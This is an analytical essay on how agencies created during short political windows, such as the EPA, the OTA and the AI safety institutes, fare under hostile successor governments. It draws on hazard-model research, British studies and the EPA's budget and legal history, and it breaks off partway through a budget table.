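# When public bodies founded in a brief political opening survive a change of government

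## What a change of government can do to a new public body

Governments create many of their agencies, institutes and rules during short periods of unusual political will, which the next government may not share. A hostile successor, meaning one that opposed a body's creation or rejects its purpose, can abolish the body, cut its budget, give it a different job, or leave it alone because changing it is not worth the political fight. Much of the systematic research on these outcomes covers the United States, where two parties alternate in power and the records are good. For example, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), by the political scientist David Lewis, tracked federal agencies over five decades using an official manual that lists every agency closed since 1933.

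Two American bodies from the early 1970s show how much the outcomes can differ. President Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, through a reorganisation plan in 1970. A president could send such a plan to Congress, and it took effect unless either house voted against it. In 1972 Congress passed a statute creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small staff that advised its members on science and technology. The OTA had the firmer start on paper, but it closed in 1995, when a new congressional majority cut off its funds. The EPA is still at work more than half a century after its founding.

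### Policy windows and hurried founders

The usual account of how openings for new bodies arise comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* described three "streams" that run through a political system more or less independently, which Signé (2026) summarizes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a matter for government, often after a crisis or an accident. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals and test whether they are feasible. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood change what officials are willing to do.

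A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and the political will to act coincide. Somebody usually has to connect the three, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes their work as showing that a favoured solution answers a problem already on officials' minds. A crisis alone does not guarantee an opening. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a dramatic event depends on the policy field and on whether organised groups are ready to use it.

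Later researchers split the window in two. In a 2015 model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which Signé also describes, a proposal is linked to a problem in an "agenda window", and politicians then adopt or drop the proposal in a separate "decision window". Veto powers and party numbers matter mainly in the decision window. A proposal can therefore get wide attention and still be dropped.

Founders who expect a political opening to close soon have good reason to choose the method that needs the fewest people's consent. A statute has to get through committees and both houses of Congress, and any of these can delay it until attention has moved elsewhere. A president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, and a department head can set up an office with a memorandum. But a successor can usually reverse an order or memorandum without getting many other people to agree.

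The legal act that creates a body or rule, known as its founding instrument, is often weak. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and David Lewis examined 425 federal agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that more than half were created by executive action rather than legislation. These agencies had less insulation, meaning design features such as fixed terms or detailed statutory duties that limit later political control. Presidents created more of them when Congress was struggling to legislate. This is a reason to judge founders who choose a quick instrument less harshly, because for many of them the realistic alternative to a fragile body was no body at all. Some hoped to add a statute later, which is called codification, but by then the political opening may have ended.

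Kingdon's framework was developed to explain how issues reach the agenda, and it explains little about what happens to a public body afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues also quote a 2016 review which found that scholars who use the framework's vocabulary often do not share its definitions. It is more useful for describing the founders' situation than for prediction. It also applies to the body's opponents. An election that brings in a hostile government opens a window for repeal, but that government also has limited time and will tend to start with whatever is easiest to undo.

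### What it takes to undo each founding instrument

The table ranks six founding instruments by the difficulty of reversing them in the United States, hardest first.

| Founding instrument | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | A new act, signed by the president or passed over a veto |
| Reorganisation plan | Congress, normally with the president | A new act, because the president's power to submit new plans lapsed at the end of 1984 |
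| Final rule | The agency that issued it, or Congress | A fresh round of rulemaking that can survive in court, or an act or joint resolution of Congress |
| Executive order | The president | A new order |
| Department order | The head of the department | A new order, on the head's own initiative or the president's instruction |
| Voluntary guidance | The agency that issued it | Withdrawal or a new edition, normally without public comment |

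Reorganisation plans are an exception to the pattern that what is made quickly can be undone quickly. Nixon's plan for the EPA would take effect unless it was voted down in Congress. Once in force, it had the standing of law, and in 1984 Congress ratified all the earlier plans by statute. The EPA therefore had a much stronger legal basis than the speed of its creation suggests, which partly explains its survival. No president since has had the same route available.

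Final rules are moderately hard to undo because of the procedure they require. An agency that wants to issue a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the law treats repeal as another act of rulemaking, so an agency under a new government has to go through the same steps. It must also give a reasoned explanation, address contrary factual findings made earlier, and consider people who have come to rely on the rule. Courts can strike down a repeal that fails to do this. They have also treated suspending a rule as equivalent to amending or repealing it, which prevents an agency from avoiding these requirements by postponing a rule indefinitely.

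Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent final rule through a fast-track joint resolution, and a "lookback" provision lets a new Congress reach rules from the last months of the old one. The agency may not then issue substantially the same rule again unless a later law allows it. A new president may be able to stop a rule that is not yet final immediately on taking office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* A proposed rule therefore gives the body's founders almost none of the protection of a final one.

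A new president can easily reverse an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a policy that changed each time the White House changed party. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. Donald Trump rescinded 78 of Joe Biden's orders and actions on the first day of his second term, according to Newsday.

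Department orders and voluntary guidance rank lower still, since undoing them doesn't need the president's attention. The gap between an executive order and a department order is small, and it is debatable which is more exposed. A president may overlook an obscure office that a cabinet secretary set up, but a new secretary can close it without asking anyone. Guidance isn't binding, so an agency can usually withdraw it without the comment period that a binding rule requires.

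The ranking measures only formal difficulty. A hostile new government can often get what it wants without changing the founding instrument, most easily through the budget.

### Authorisation and appropriation

Congress authorises and funds agencies in two steps. An authorisation is a law that creates or continues a body and permits it to act. An appropriation is a separate law, normally passed every year, that lets the body commit public money. The Constitution gives Congress the power over spending, but the two-step sequence comes from House and Senate rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012) explains.

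The sequence rests on the chambers' own rules, so the chambers can set it aside, and they do so on a large scale. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2025) identified 1,326 authorisations that had expired before fiscal year 2025 began. Congress still provided about $500 billion that year for activities under 457 of them. The 2026 edition adds that Congress has often suspended or waived the rules that could block such spending.

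A public body can operate for years after its authorisation lapses if Congress keeps funding it, but it cannot operate without an appropriation, even if its authorisation remains in force. The OTA's statute stayed on the books after 1995, but the agency had no money to pay staff. Cutting off funding is attractive to a hostile majority because Congress has to pass annual spending bills in some form anyway, while a bill to abolish an agency needs separate legislative time and votes. Congress can also attach conditions to an appropriation, including a ban on using the money to enforce a particular rule.

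Bodies created by executive action usually have no authorisation of their own. They work under the general powers of a parent department and are funded from its appropriation. This spares the founders a fight in Congress, but it also means that few legislators have ever voted for the body. Lewis gives this as one reason to expect agencies with a statute to last longer, since they have a better chance of winning supporters on the authorising and appropriations committees. A body funded within a larger budget may escape the notice of a hostile Congress, but it has little protection from a department secretary who opposes it.

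### What counts as survival

Most arguments about whether a body "survived" a change of government are partly arguments about the word. Termination here means the end of a body as a distinct organisation, even if some of its work passes to another. That is a clear line and researchers need one, but it leaves out much of what founders and opponents care about. Six survival measures, scored separately, give a fuller picture:

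- Legal existence: whether the founding instrument, or a later one that replaced it, is still in force.
- Budget: the money the body can spend, compared with what it had before the change of government.
- Staff and leadership: how many people work there, how many of the experienced ones remain, and whether anyone permanent is in charge.
- Function: whether the body still does the work for which its founders created it.
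- Independence: whether it can reach and publish a conclusion that its political superiors dislike.
- Published output: the reports, decisions, standards or test results that outsiders can read and count.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and other transport, shows why legal existence, function and independence need separate scores. Congress eliminated it in 1995 and created a Surface Transportation Board, inside the Department of Transportation, to carry out its remaining functions. The commission scores zero on legal existence but gets a partial score on function, because the board took over the duties that Congress still wanted performed. A railway with a pending case would have gone through much the same kind of proceeding. Independence is harder to score because it depends on who could overrule each body's decisions, and we can't determine that just from the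 fact that the commission stood outside the cabinet departments and the board did not.

In 1994, Republicans campaigning for control of Congress called for abolishing three science agencies in the Interior Department: the National Biological Service, the Bureau of Mines and the US Geological Survey. After they won, the Geological Survey survived and absorbed most of the National Biological Service's staff and work, but the service lost its legal existence and separate leadership. The Bureau of Mines lost its name, its staff and most of its functions.

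A yes-or-no coding of whether an agency was terminated treats the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service alike. Lewis counts an agency as terminated when its name, location and function have all changed, even if many of its staff carry on elsewhere, though he qualifies the National Biological Service case with "arguably". That rule is reasonable for estimating how often agencies close, but the two cases had very different results for a founder who cared mainly about keeping biologists in government research.

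A public body can be at risk even when its name and statute are intact. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) distinguishes four ways in which institutions change. Displacement replaces the old rules with new ones. Layering adds new rules to the old ones, which can alter how the old ones work. The other two leave the formal rules unchanged and are much harder to see from outside.

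In conversion, the organisation or rule stays, but the people in control use it for different purposes. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts. Corporations persuaded federal courts that the law's ban on combinations "in restraint of trade" also covered union organising. In drift, circumstances change and opponents only have to stop the rule from being updated. The US minimum wage is not indexed to inflation, so its value falls every year that Congress does nothing. A technical standard can drift too, if the technology changes and nobody pays for a new edition.

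Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, explains why opponents with the power to govern might choose these slower methods. Their choice depends on how easily they can reach their goals inside the existing framework and how hard it would be to replace it. Where formal repeal is difficult, he expects conversion if the framework leaves a lot of discretion, and drift if the rules are too tight to bend. Outright revision or elimination is most likely when both barriers are low. Hacker adds that any of the indirect methods makes formal abolition easier later if it weakens the policy's supporters.

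Mahoney and Thelen disagree with part of this. They expect conversion where defenders have weak veto powers, reasoning that a strong veto can block a new interpretation as well as a new rule. Their view fits where the same people can block both, but in an American agency they often cannot. Only Congress can repeal the statute, while the president nominates the agency's head and can change its priorities, so a hostile successor may find the agency hard to abolish but easy to redirect. Hacker's version seems the better guide for such bodies. He contrasts public pensions, whose detailed formulas leave administrators little room, with tax breaks for workplace benefits, which employers can shape almost as they like. This suggests that an agency would be harder to redirect if its statute spelled out what it must produce, and by when.

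Hacker's evidence comes from social programmes, so it may not apply to small public bodies. The largest of these programmes have millions of beneficiaries who will fight a cut. An advisory office with a few dozen staff has no such following, so its opponents may close it openly instead of weakening it by stealth.

Most of the AI bodies and rules of 2023 and 2024 rest on the weaker founding instruments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. Both are voluntary guidance, though Congress had ordered the framework by statute. An executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI models, and in September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reporting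 regular. The department created the US AI Safety Institute, announced on 1 November 2023, by its own decision and placed it inside NIST. British ministers likewise decided to create the UK's AI Safety Institute, announced the next day, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Japan created its institute by executive decision in February 2024, as did Canada and South Korea in November 2024. None of these institutes had its own statute when it opened.

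## How often agencies are closed and what raises the risk

For much of the twentieth century, political scientists assumed that government agencies would last more or less indefinitely. Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that an agency becomes safer as it ages because it builds ties with the groups it serves. Herbert Kaufman tested the idea in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* by comparing the agencies inside the federal executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 agencies across the two dates, only 27 had closed.

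Counting 27 closures among 421 agencies makes closure look rarer than it was, because more than half of those agencies appeared only on the 1973 list and had no chance to close before the count. The 27 closures are about 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923. Even that is too low as a general estimate, because comparing the 1923 and 1973 lists misses every agency that opened and closed in between. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and those may be less durable.

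### Counting closures year by year

Lewis avoided the survivor problem by following agencies from their founding. He listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, recording each one's start date and any end date. By the end of 1997, 251 had closed. His 2002 article puts this at 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. The figure is also 59% in his later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), which uses a slightly revised list in which 250 of 423 agencies had closed.

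Lewis does not count a mere change of name or location as a closure, but he does not distinguish closures by motive. When the government set up a single agency for drug enforcement, four older narcotics agencies closed. Lewis counts all four as terminated, even though supporters of tougher enforcement had got what they wanted. He says he cannot reliably separate such cases from hostile closures, so his totals include both and must overstate the rate of hostile closure.

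The closure of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics is closer to what founders fear. Its forecasts of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and Southern conservatives had objected to the racial overtones of its community survey in Mississippi. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' organisation, had consistently opposed it. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other services in the department.

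A total for the whole period is hard to apply to a particular body, because some agencies had fifty years in which to close and others had one. Researchers therefore use the hazard rate, which is the chance that a body still open at the start of a year closes during that year. Lewis's data record 251 closures in 6,550 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency observed for one year), so the average hazard is about 3.8% a year. At that rate, roughly one agency in seven would close during a four-year presidential term. This is a reasonable starting estimate for an American agency if we know nothing else about it.

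### What political turnover does to the risk

To find out what raises or lowers the hazard, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical research on survival times. It assumes that all agencies share one pattern of risk as they age, and that each condition an agency faces multiplies this risk by a constant amount:

hazard at age t = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard at age t when every x is zero. For most conditions, x is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and b is Lewis's estimate of its coefficient. One condition is an unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president at the agency's founding. Its coefficient in his first model is 0.52, which multiplies the hazard by exp(0.52), or about 1.7. A negative coefficient lowers the hazard.

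Using this method, Lewis found that an unfriendly president raises an agency's hazard of closure by about 67%. Unified government, in which one party holds both the presidency and Congress, roughly doubles it. Agencies with a statute have about half the hazard of those the executive created alone. This last result contradicts Kaufman, who found no difference between the two kinds.

A change of party in the House of Representatives alone matters much less, with an estimated increase in the hazard of about 30% that passes only a lenient statistical test. When Lewis replaced party labels with scores for how liberal or conservative politicians were, a large shift in the president's position raised the hazard by 46%, while the effect of a shift in the House was only 4%. The likely reason is that closing an agency usually takes both branches, so a friendly president or Congress can protect it.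 The OTA lacked this protection because it worked for Congress, and a hostile Congress could close it even under a Democratic president.

Lewis expected large agencies to be safer than small ones. He measured size roughly, by whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget. The effect was in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from zero.

### A worked example

Lewis's second model adds a term for the most complete kind of turnover, in which an agency founded under one party's unified government faces unified government by the other. Leaving the control variables aside, the coefficients are:

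- 0.41 for an unfriendly president
- 0.56 for unified government
- −0.14 for an unfriendly House majority
- 0.75 for complete turnover
- −0.68 for creation by statute

Suppose a US department set up a body on its own authority in 2023, under a Democratic president and a Republican House. In 2025 the body faces a Republican president and Republican majorities in both chambers, so the president is now unfriendly and the government is unified. The House has not changed hands since the founding, so the terms for an unfriendly majority and for complete turnover stay at zero. The hazard of closure is therefore exp(0.41 + 0.56), or about 2.6, times what it was in 2023.

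A statute would have lowered the hazard after the change of government to about 1.3 times the 2023 hazard of the body without one. A change of government also multiplies the hazard of a body with a statute by 2.6, but from a starting level half as high.

The table gives the results for this case and for complete turnover. Its last column assumes that the new political conditions last four years and that the hazard in the reference case is 3% a year. That rate is a little below Lewis's average because the average includes hostile years.

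| Situation | Sum of coefficients | Hazard compared with the reference case | Chance of closing within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case: no statute, divided government, founders' party still holds the White House and the House | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| No statute, unfriendly president, unified government, same party in the House as at the founding | 0.97 | 2.6 | 28% |
| The same, with a statute | 0.29 | 1.3 | 15% |
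| No statute, complete turnover from one party's unified government to the other's | 1.58 | 4.9 | 47% |

For an agency whose founders held unified power, the hazard rises to about 2.8 times its level in the agency's early years, not the 4.9 times in the last row. The agency already operated under unified government when it opened, so the unified-government term does not change, and the increase is exp(0.41 − 0.14 + 0.75).

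Lewis's text gives a lower figure for complete turnover, an increase of 236%, or about 3.4 times. He seems to have added the percentage increases, but effects in a Cox model multiply, as the conversion formula in his 2004 article shows. The coefficients 0.41, 0.56 and 0.75 correspond to increases of 51%, 75% and 112%, which add up to 238%. A few pages later he puts the increase at "over 260%" for the first year of a new administration. The coefficient for a new administration is 0.20, an increase of 22%, which brings the sum to 260%. With all four terms included, the increase is about 385%, so his text understates his own estimate.

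None of these multipliers is precise. The 95% range for the 2.6 is about 1.6 to 4.3 if the errors in the two coefficients behind it are independent. Lewis also found higher hazards under Republican presidents and, less certainly, in the first year of an administration. Including both controls would raise the 2.6 to about 4.7 for 2025.

Although the sample includes 426 agencies, the estimate for complete turnover rests on little history. Between 1946 and 1997, Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress only in 1953 and 1954, so the estimate depends on agencies that Democrats founded before 1953 and those that Republicans founded in those two years. The Korean War also ended in 1953, and although Lewis controlled for war and for temporary agencies, the estimate may still reflect some ordinary demobilisation. When he limited the analysis to the 247 agencies with usable budget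 data, the coefficient fell to 0.53, with a standard error of 0.43, which is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The sequence in the 2023 example was rarer still. Only agencies founded in 1947 or 1948, under Harry Truman and a Republican House, went through it before the data end. The figure of 2.6 combines two effects that Lewis estimated largely from other situations. It supports the claim that such a body is in much more danger than before, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the danger has doubled or quadrupled.

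### Why insulated agencies last longer

It is a little puzzling that a statute protects an agency, because a hostile majority that wins an election can repeal it. Two theories from 1989 explain why politicians insulate agencies anyway. Terry Moe argued that a coalition in power worries about losing the next election, and that interest groups will reward it less for gains they expect to be short-lived. The coalition therefore builds protections into the agency's structure, such as fixed terms for its leaders.

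Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast saw insulation as part of a bargain. The House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the existing one, but each has reason to fear that another will distort it afterwards, and the president has the most opportunity to do so. A promise not to interfere isn't believable on its own, but detailed statutory duties and required procedures make it believable by removing some of the means of interference.

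Both theories assume that the protections will last, and Lewis asked why they should. One reason is that passing any law in the United States is difficult. He added that Congress often doesn't want to close an insulated agency. If a president has little control over an agency, its decisions should stay closer to what the median member of Congress prefers, and that preference shifts more slowly than control of the presidency.

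As a senator in the 1930s, Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways because he thought a cabinet department would be too exposed to political interference. But as president he complained that transport policy was fragmented, and he came to support a single department that would answer to him.

Lewis tested whether agencies with insulating features lasted longer, this time controlling for what each agency did and whether government was divided when the agency was founded. The table shows four of these features. The hazards come from his Cox model, and the survival figures come from a separate model of how long agencies last.

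| Feature | Share of agencies | Hazard compared with agencies lacking the feature | Estimated chance of surviving fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 0.54 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Outside the normal White House budget review | 9% | 0.30 | About 60%, against 20% |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | 0.63 | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limits on how many leaders come from one party | 5% | 0.46 | More than twice as high |

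The evidence for fixed terms is the weakest of the four. The estimate is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold, and it misses even that when Lewis uses more cautious standard errors. This also weakens his argument that agencies survive partly because Congress likes their decisions. He had no direct measure of those decisions, so he relied on fixed terms and party limits, which do little by themselves to make an agency harder to close. He assumed that agencies insulated in these ways stayed closer to what Congress wanted.

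Agencies run by a board or commission had about twice the hazard of closure of those with a single head, after Lewis accounted for other features. Regulatory agencies had less than half the hazard of other agencies.

An agency with strong supporters at its founding is more likely to get a detailed statute with these features, and the same supporters may defend it later. Lewis's controls can't fully separate the effect of the features from the effect of that support. Founders who add fixed terms to a body that few legislators care about should expect less benefit than the table implies.

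All four features also protect agencies mainly from the president. Congress closed the OTA even though it was outside White House budget review and so belonged to one of the safest groups in the data.

### Age and budget deficits

Downs expected an agency's risk to be highest just after its founding and to fall from then on. The theories of insulation imply roughly the opposite, since an agency is best protected while the coalition that founded it is still in power. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that the risk starts low, rises to a peak and then declines. Politicians don't know at first whether a new agency will be competent or loyal, and they learn mostly from occasional failures and scandals. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, they wait until the evidence against it has built up. The risk later declines because the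 agencies that are left have mostly shown that they are acceptable.

They tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones. Of these, 227 had closed by the end of 1997. The hazard of closure did rise and then fall, peaking about five years after founding, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. The article's conclusion puts it at 12 years, and a year-by-year version of the analysis finds nearly equal peaks in years two and five. The difference in hazard between the first year and the fifth is only just significant at the 10% level. It seems safest to treat roughly the first decade as the dangerous period, and surviving the first year or two as weak evidence that a body is secure.

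Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures when deficits were high, although most plans to close agencies promise savings. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance and relocation costs and often has to buy off opponents with other spending. Much of the work also usually continues elsewhere. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, cited a Congressional Budget Office study that had put the savings from an earlier plan at $3.5 million.

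The deficit result is fairly fragile. Governments may create large new agencies in good years and close smaller ones to make room for them, as happened with drug enforcement. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect shrank, and in the Cox model it was no longer statistically significant. Their result for divided government fits Lewis's earlier work better. They found that the hazard of closure was more than 60% higher when one party controlled both branches.

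### Evidence from Britain

In theory, British agencies should be more at risk of closure than American ones, because a new governing party faces fewer obstacles than a new president. With a majority in the House of Commons, it can usually pass the laws it wants, and it can close many public bodies without passing a law.

In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the UK's executive agencies, semi-separate units that carry out tasks for government departments, between 1989 and 2012. Politics affected closures more than performance did. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise the risk of closure, and replacement agencies did no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on government appropriations were somewhat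 less likely to be closed.

These results give founders little reason to hope that good work will save a body from a hostile successor. They also suggest that a new minister from the same party may want to make a mark by replacing a body that a predecessor created, a threat the American studies don't measure.

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, reached a different conclusion about party politics. They followed 723 British bodies between 1985 and 2008, including regulators and expert committees, that were meant to work at arm's length from ministers. Bodies were not at greater risk of closure when the current government was politically further from the one that had founded them. Right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones, whoever had founded them.

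The two British studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies and measured the distance between governments on a left-right scale, while James and colleagues also looked at changes of minister. Britain had only one change of governing party between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997, so the finding of no party effect is weak evidence that a hostile successor government is harmless to agencies.

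Greasley and Hanretty also found that regulators lasted longer than other bodies. They explain this by the damage that closing an independent regulator can do to a government's reputation, since investors and the public may see it as a broken promise. The Food Standards Agency, founded in 2000 after a series of food scares, is an example of a regulator that survived. According to press reports, the government that took office in 2010 considered abolishing it. The agency kept its food safety role but lost most of its responsibility for labelling and for checking that food was what it was sold as. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

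British bodies were closed more often under heavily indebted governments, the reverse of the American result. However, Greasley and Hanretty used total debt, while Carpenter and Lewis used the yearly deficit. Closing a body may also be politically easier where ministers need fewer people's consent. A shortage of public money therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a particular body will close.

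### What the counts leave out

Lewis's American data end in 1997 and leave out advisory bodies, research and educational institutions, and any office too small for the government's official manual. A small technical office inside a research agency such as NIST would probably not have qualified. Such an office might be easier to close than the agencies he studied, or too obscure for anyone to bother closing, but his data don't show which.

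The counts also measure organisations, not the work they do. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 programmes that the federal government established between 1971 and 2003. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. These changes came faster when control of Congress switched parties, and programme closures jumped in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Political turnover therefore threatens programmes as well as the organisations that run them.

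An agency can also lose most of its money or staff and still count as surviving. Carpenter and Lewis set such cases aside, partly because they considered them rare and partly because deep cuts often lead to formal closure. That was reasonable for the period they studied, but it is harder to defend after the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development in 2025, before Congress had passed any law to abolish it. Lewis also counts a body as surviving if it keeps its place in government under a new name and with a new purpose. By his rule, the US AI Safety Institute did not close when the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025.

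## Checking legal duties with the case of the Environmental Protection Agency

A hostile government will find it harder to weaken an agency if the law requires the agency to carry out specific tasks by set dates, and if outsiders can sue when it doesn't. The EPA has many such duties, and it has faced three hostile periods: 1981 to 1983 under Ronald Reagan, 2017 to 2021 under Donald Trump, and Trump's second term since January 2025. The agency is still open, but it is less clear how much of its work the duties protected.

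### From a reorganisation plan to binding duties

Nixon sent Congress his plan for the agency on 9 July 1970. In his message (EPA, *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970*, 1970), he complained that the government's environmental work had grown piecemeal. The new agency took over staff and functions from three departments and several smaller bodies, according to *An Agency For The Environment*. Nixon's list of its main tasks, quoted by the Nixon Foundation, included setting and enforcing standards, researching the harm pollution does, and helping others reduce it through grants and technical advice.

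The plan mostly moved existing powers into one place. The binding duties came from Congress, starting with the Clean Air Act amendments that Nixon signed on 31 December 1970, four weeks after the agency opened. The amendments gave the EPA 30 days to propose national limits for the main air pollutants and another 90 to make them final. States then had nine months to submit plans for meeting the limits. Over the next six years Congress passed laws on water pollution, drinking water, hazardous waste and toxic chemicals, and in 1980 it added Superfund, a programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites.

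The EPA's duties come from many separate statutes, and Congress has never passed one law that defines the agency's overall purpose. To abolish the agency, Congress would have to go through these statutes and decide which duties to repeal and which to give to another body.

### How outsiders can enforce a duty

An agency's legal duty, such as issuing a rule, is much easier to enforce when the statute sets a deadline, because a judge only has to check whether the date has passed. Without a deadline, a challenger has to persuade the judge that the delay has become unreasonable, and judges give agencies a lot of room.

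The Clean Air Act also has a citizen-suit provision, which lets people and groups with a stake in the matter bring such a case. They give the EPA 60 days' notice and then sue its administrator for failing to perform a duty that the Act makes mandatory. If they win, the judge can order the agency to act on a fixed schedule and make the government pay their legal costs. Most other main pollution laws have similar provisions.

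A judge in a citizen suit can order the EPA to issue a rule but normally cannot decide how strict it should be, so a hostile administrator can comply by issuing a weak one. Enforcement can also be very slow. In a case before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews national air rules, two environmental groups argue that the EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards for all types of incinerator, according to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*. Presidents of both parties held office in that time.

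Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, objected that these suits let advocacy groups and a friendly agency agree on new priorities in a private settlement, a practice he called "sue and settle". The objection has some merit, but it applies mainly under friendly administrations, because a hostile one can refuse to settle.

If the EPA issues a weaker rule or repeals an old one, opponents can ask a court to review the decision. The requirement to justify a repeal comes largely from a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against the Reagan administration, which had dropped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without adequately explaining why. A year later, in *Chevron*, the Court sided with the administration. It upheld a 1981 EPA policy that let states treat a whole factory as one source of pollution, and told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

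The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. A hostile EPA can therefore lose even if its reading is reasonable. But if it wins, a later administration will find it much harder to restore the old reading.

State governments also provide protection, because they run many federal pollution programmes. State inspectors and permits remain in place if the federal government loses interest, and members of Congress from both parties have reason to defend the grants that help pay for them. For fiscal year 2020 the Trump administration requested $580.3 million for one set of these grants. Congress provided $1.08 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. EPA FY2020 Appropriations*.

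Firms that have paid to comply with a rule may also defend it. By 2018 power companies had spent billions of dollars on equipment to meet limits on mercury pollution, and their trade associations asked the EPA to leave the limits alone. In 2020 the agency withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but kept the limits. Firms are less dependable defenders of the agency's capacity. When the EPA announced large staff cuts in 2025, the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, supported the agency's review of its resources, as Stein (2025) reported for NPR.

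### Anne Gorsuch's EPA, 1981 to 1983

Reagan chose Anne Gorsuch, a lawyer and former Colorado state legislator, to run the EPA in 1981. She argued that the agency could do its job with less money and fewer people, and that the states should take over more of the work.

According to EPA figures, the agency's workforce fell from 13,078 in fiscal year 1980 to 10,832 in 1983, a drop of 17%. Its budget fell from $4.67 billion to $3.69 billion, about a third after inflation. The staff figures are a better measure of the cuts, because the budget included grants for sewage works that varied by billions from year to year. Gorsuch also abolished the agency's enforcement office and spread its lawyers among other offices, and the number of cases the EPA sent for prosecution dropped sharply.

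Two House subcommittees chaired by Democrats then began to investigate Superfund. They suspected that officials were treating polluters leniently and timing clean-up grants to help Republican candidates. On Reagan's instructions, Gorsuch refused to hand over enforcement files, and in December 1982 the House voted 259 to 105 to hold her in contempt.

Reagan dismissed Rita Lavelle, the head of Superfund, in February 1983, and a jury later convicted her of perjury. Gorsuch resigned on 9 March. Her acting successor, John Hernandez, left within weeks, after investigators learned that he had let Dow Chemical comment on a draft report about dioxin pollution. The published version left out the draft's conclusion that Dow was the main source.

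Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator. The workforce passed its 1980 level in fiscal year 1987 and reached 14,442 in 1988. *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, points out that Reagan later reversed the cuts he had first sought.

This reversal came from a House majority that could demand documents and hold hearings, and from a scandal that was reducing Reagan's support. Deadlines and citizen suits did little to bring it about. The EPA's duties probably helped indirectly, since investigators could compare the agency's work at waste sites with what the Superfund law required.

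Congress also responded by writing stricter duties. In 1984 it ordered the EPA to set treatment standards that hazardous waste had to meet before companies could bury it. If the agency missed the final deadline, a ban on burying the waste would take effect automatically. The ban would have hurt the companies that produced the waste, so they had a reason to want the EPA to meet the deadline.

### Proposed cuts and court rulings, 2017 to 2021

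Every year, the first Trump administration asked for deep cuts to the EPA and Congress rejected them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2021 Appropriations* (2020). The table compares three of those requests, and one from Trump's second term, with the budgets Congress enacted.

| Fiscal year | Request | Change sought from previous year's budget | Enacted budget | Actual change |
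|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $5.66 billion | −30% | $8.82 billion | +10% |
| 2020 | $6.22 billion | −30% | $9.06 billion | +2% |
| 2021 | $6.66 billion | −26% | $9.24 billion | +2% |
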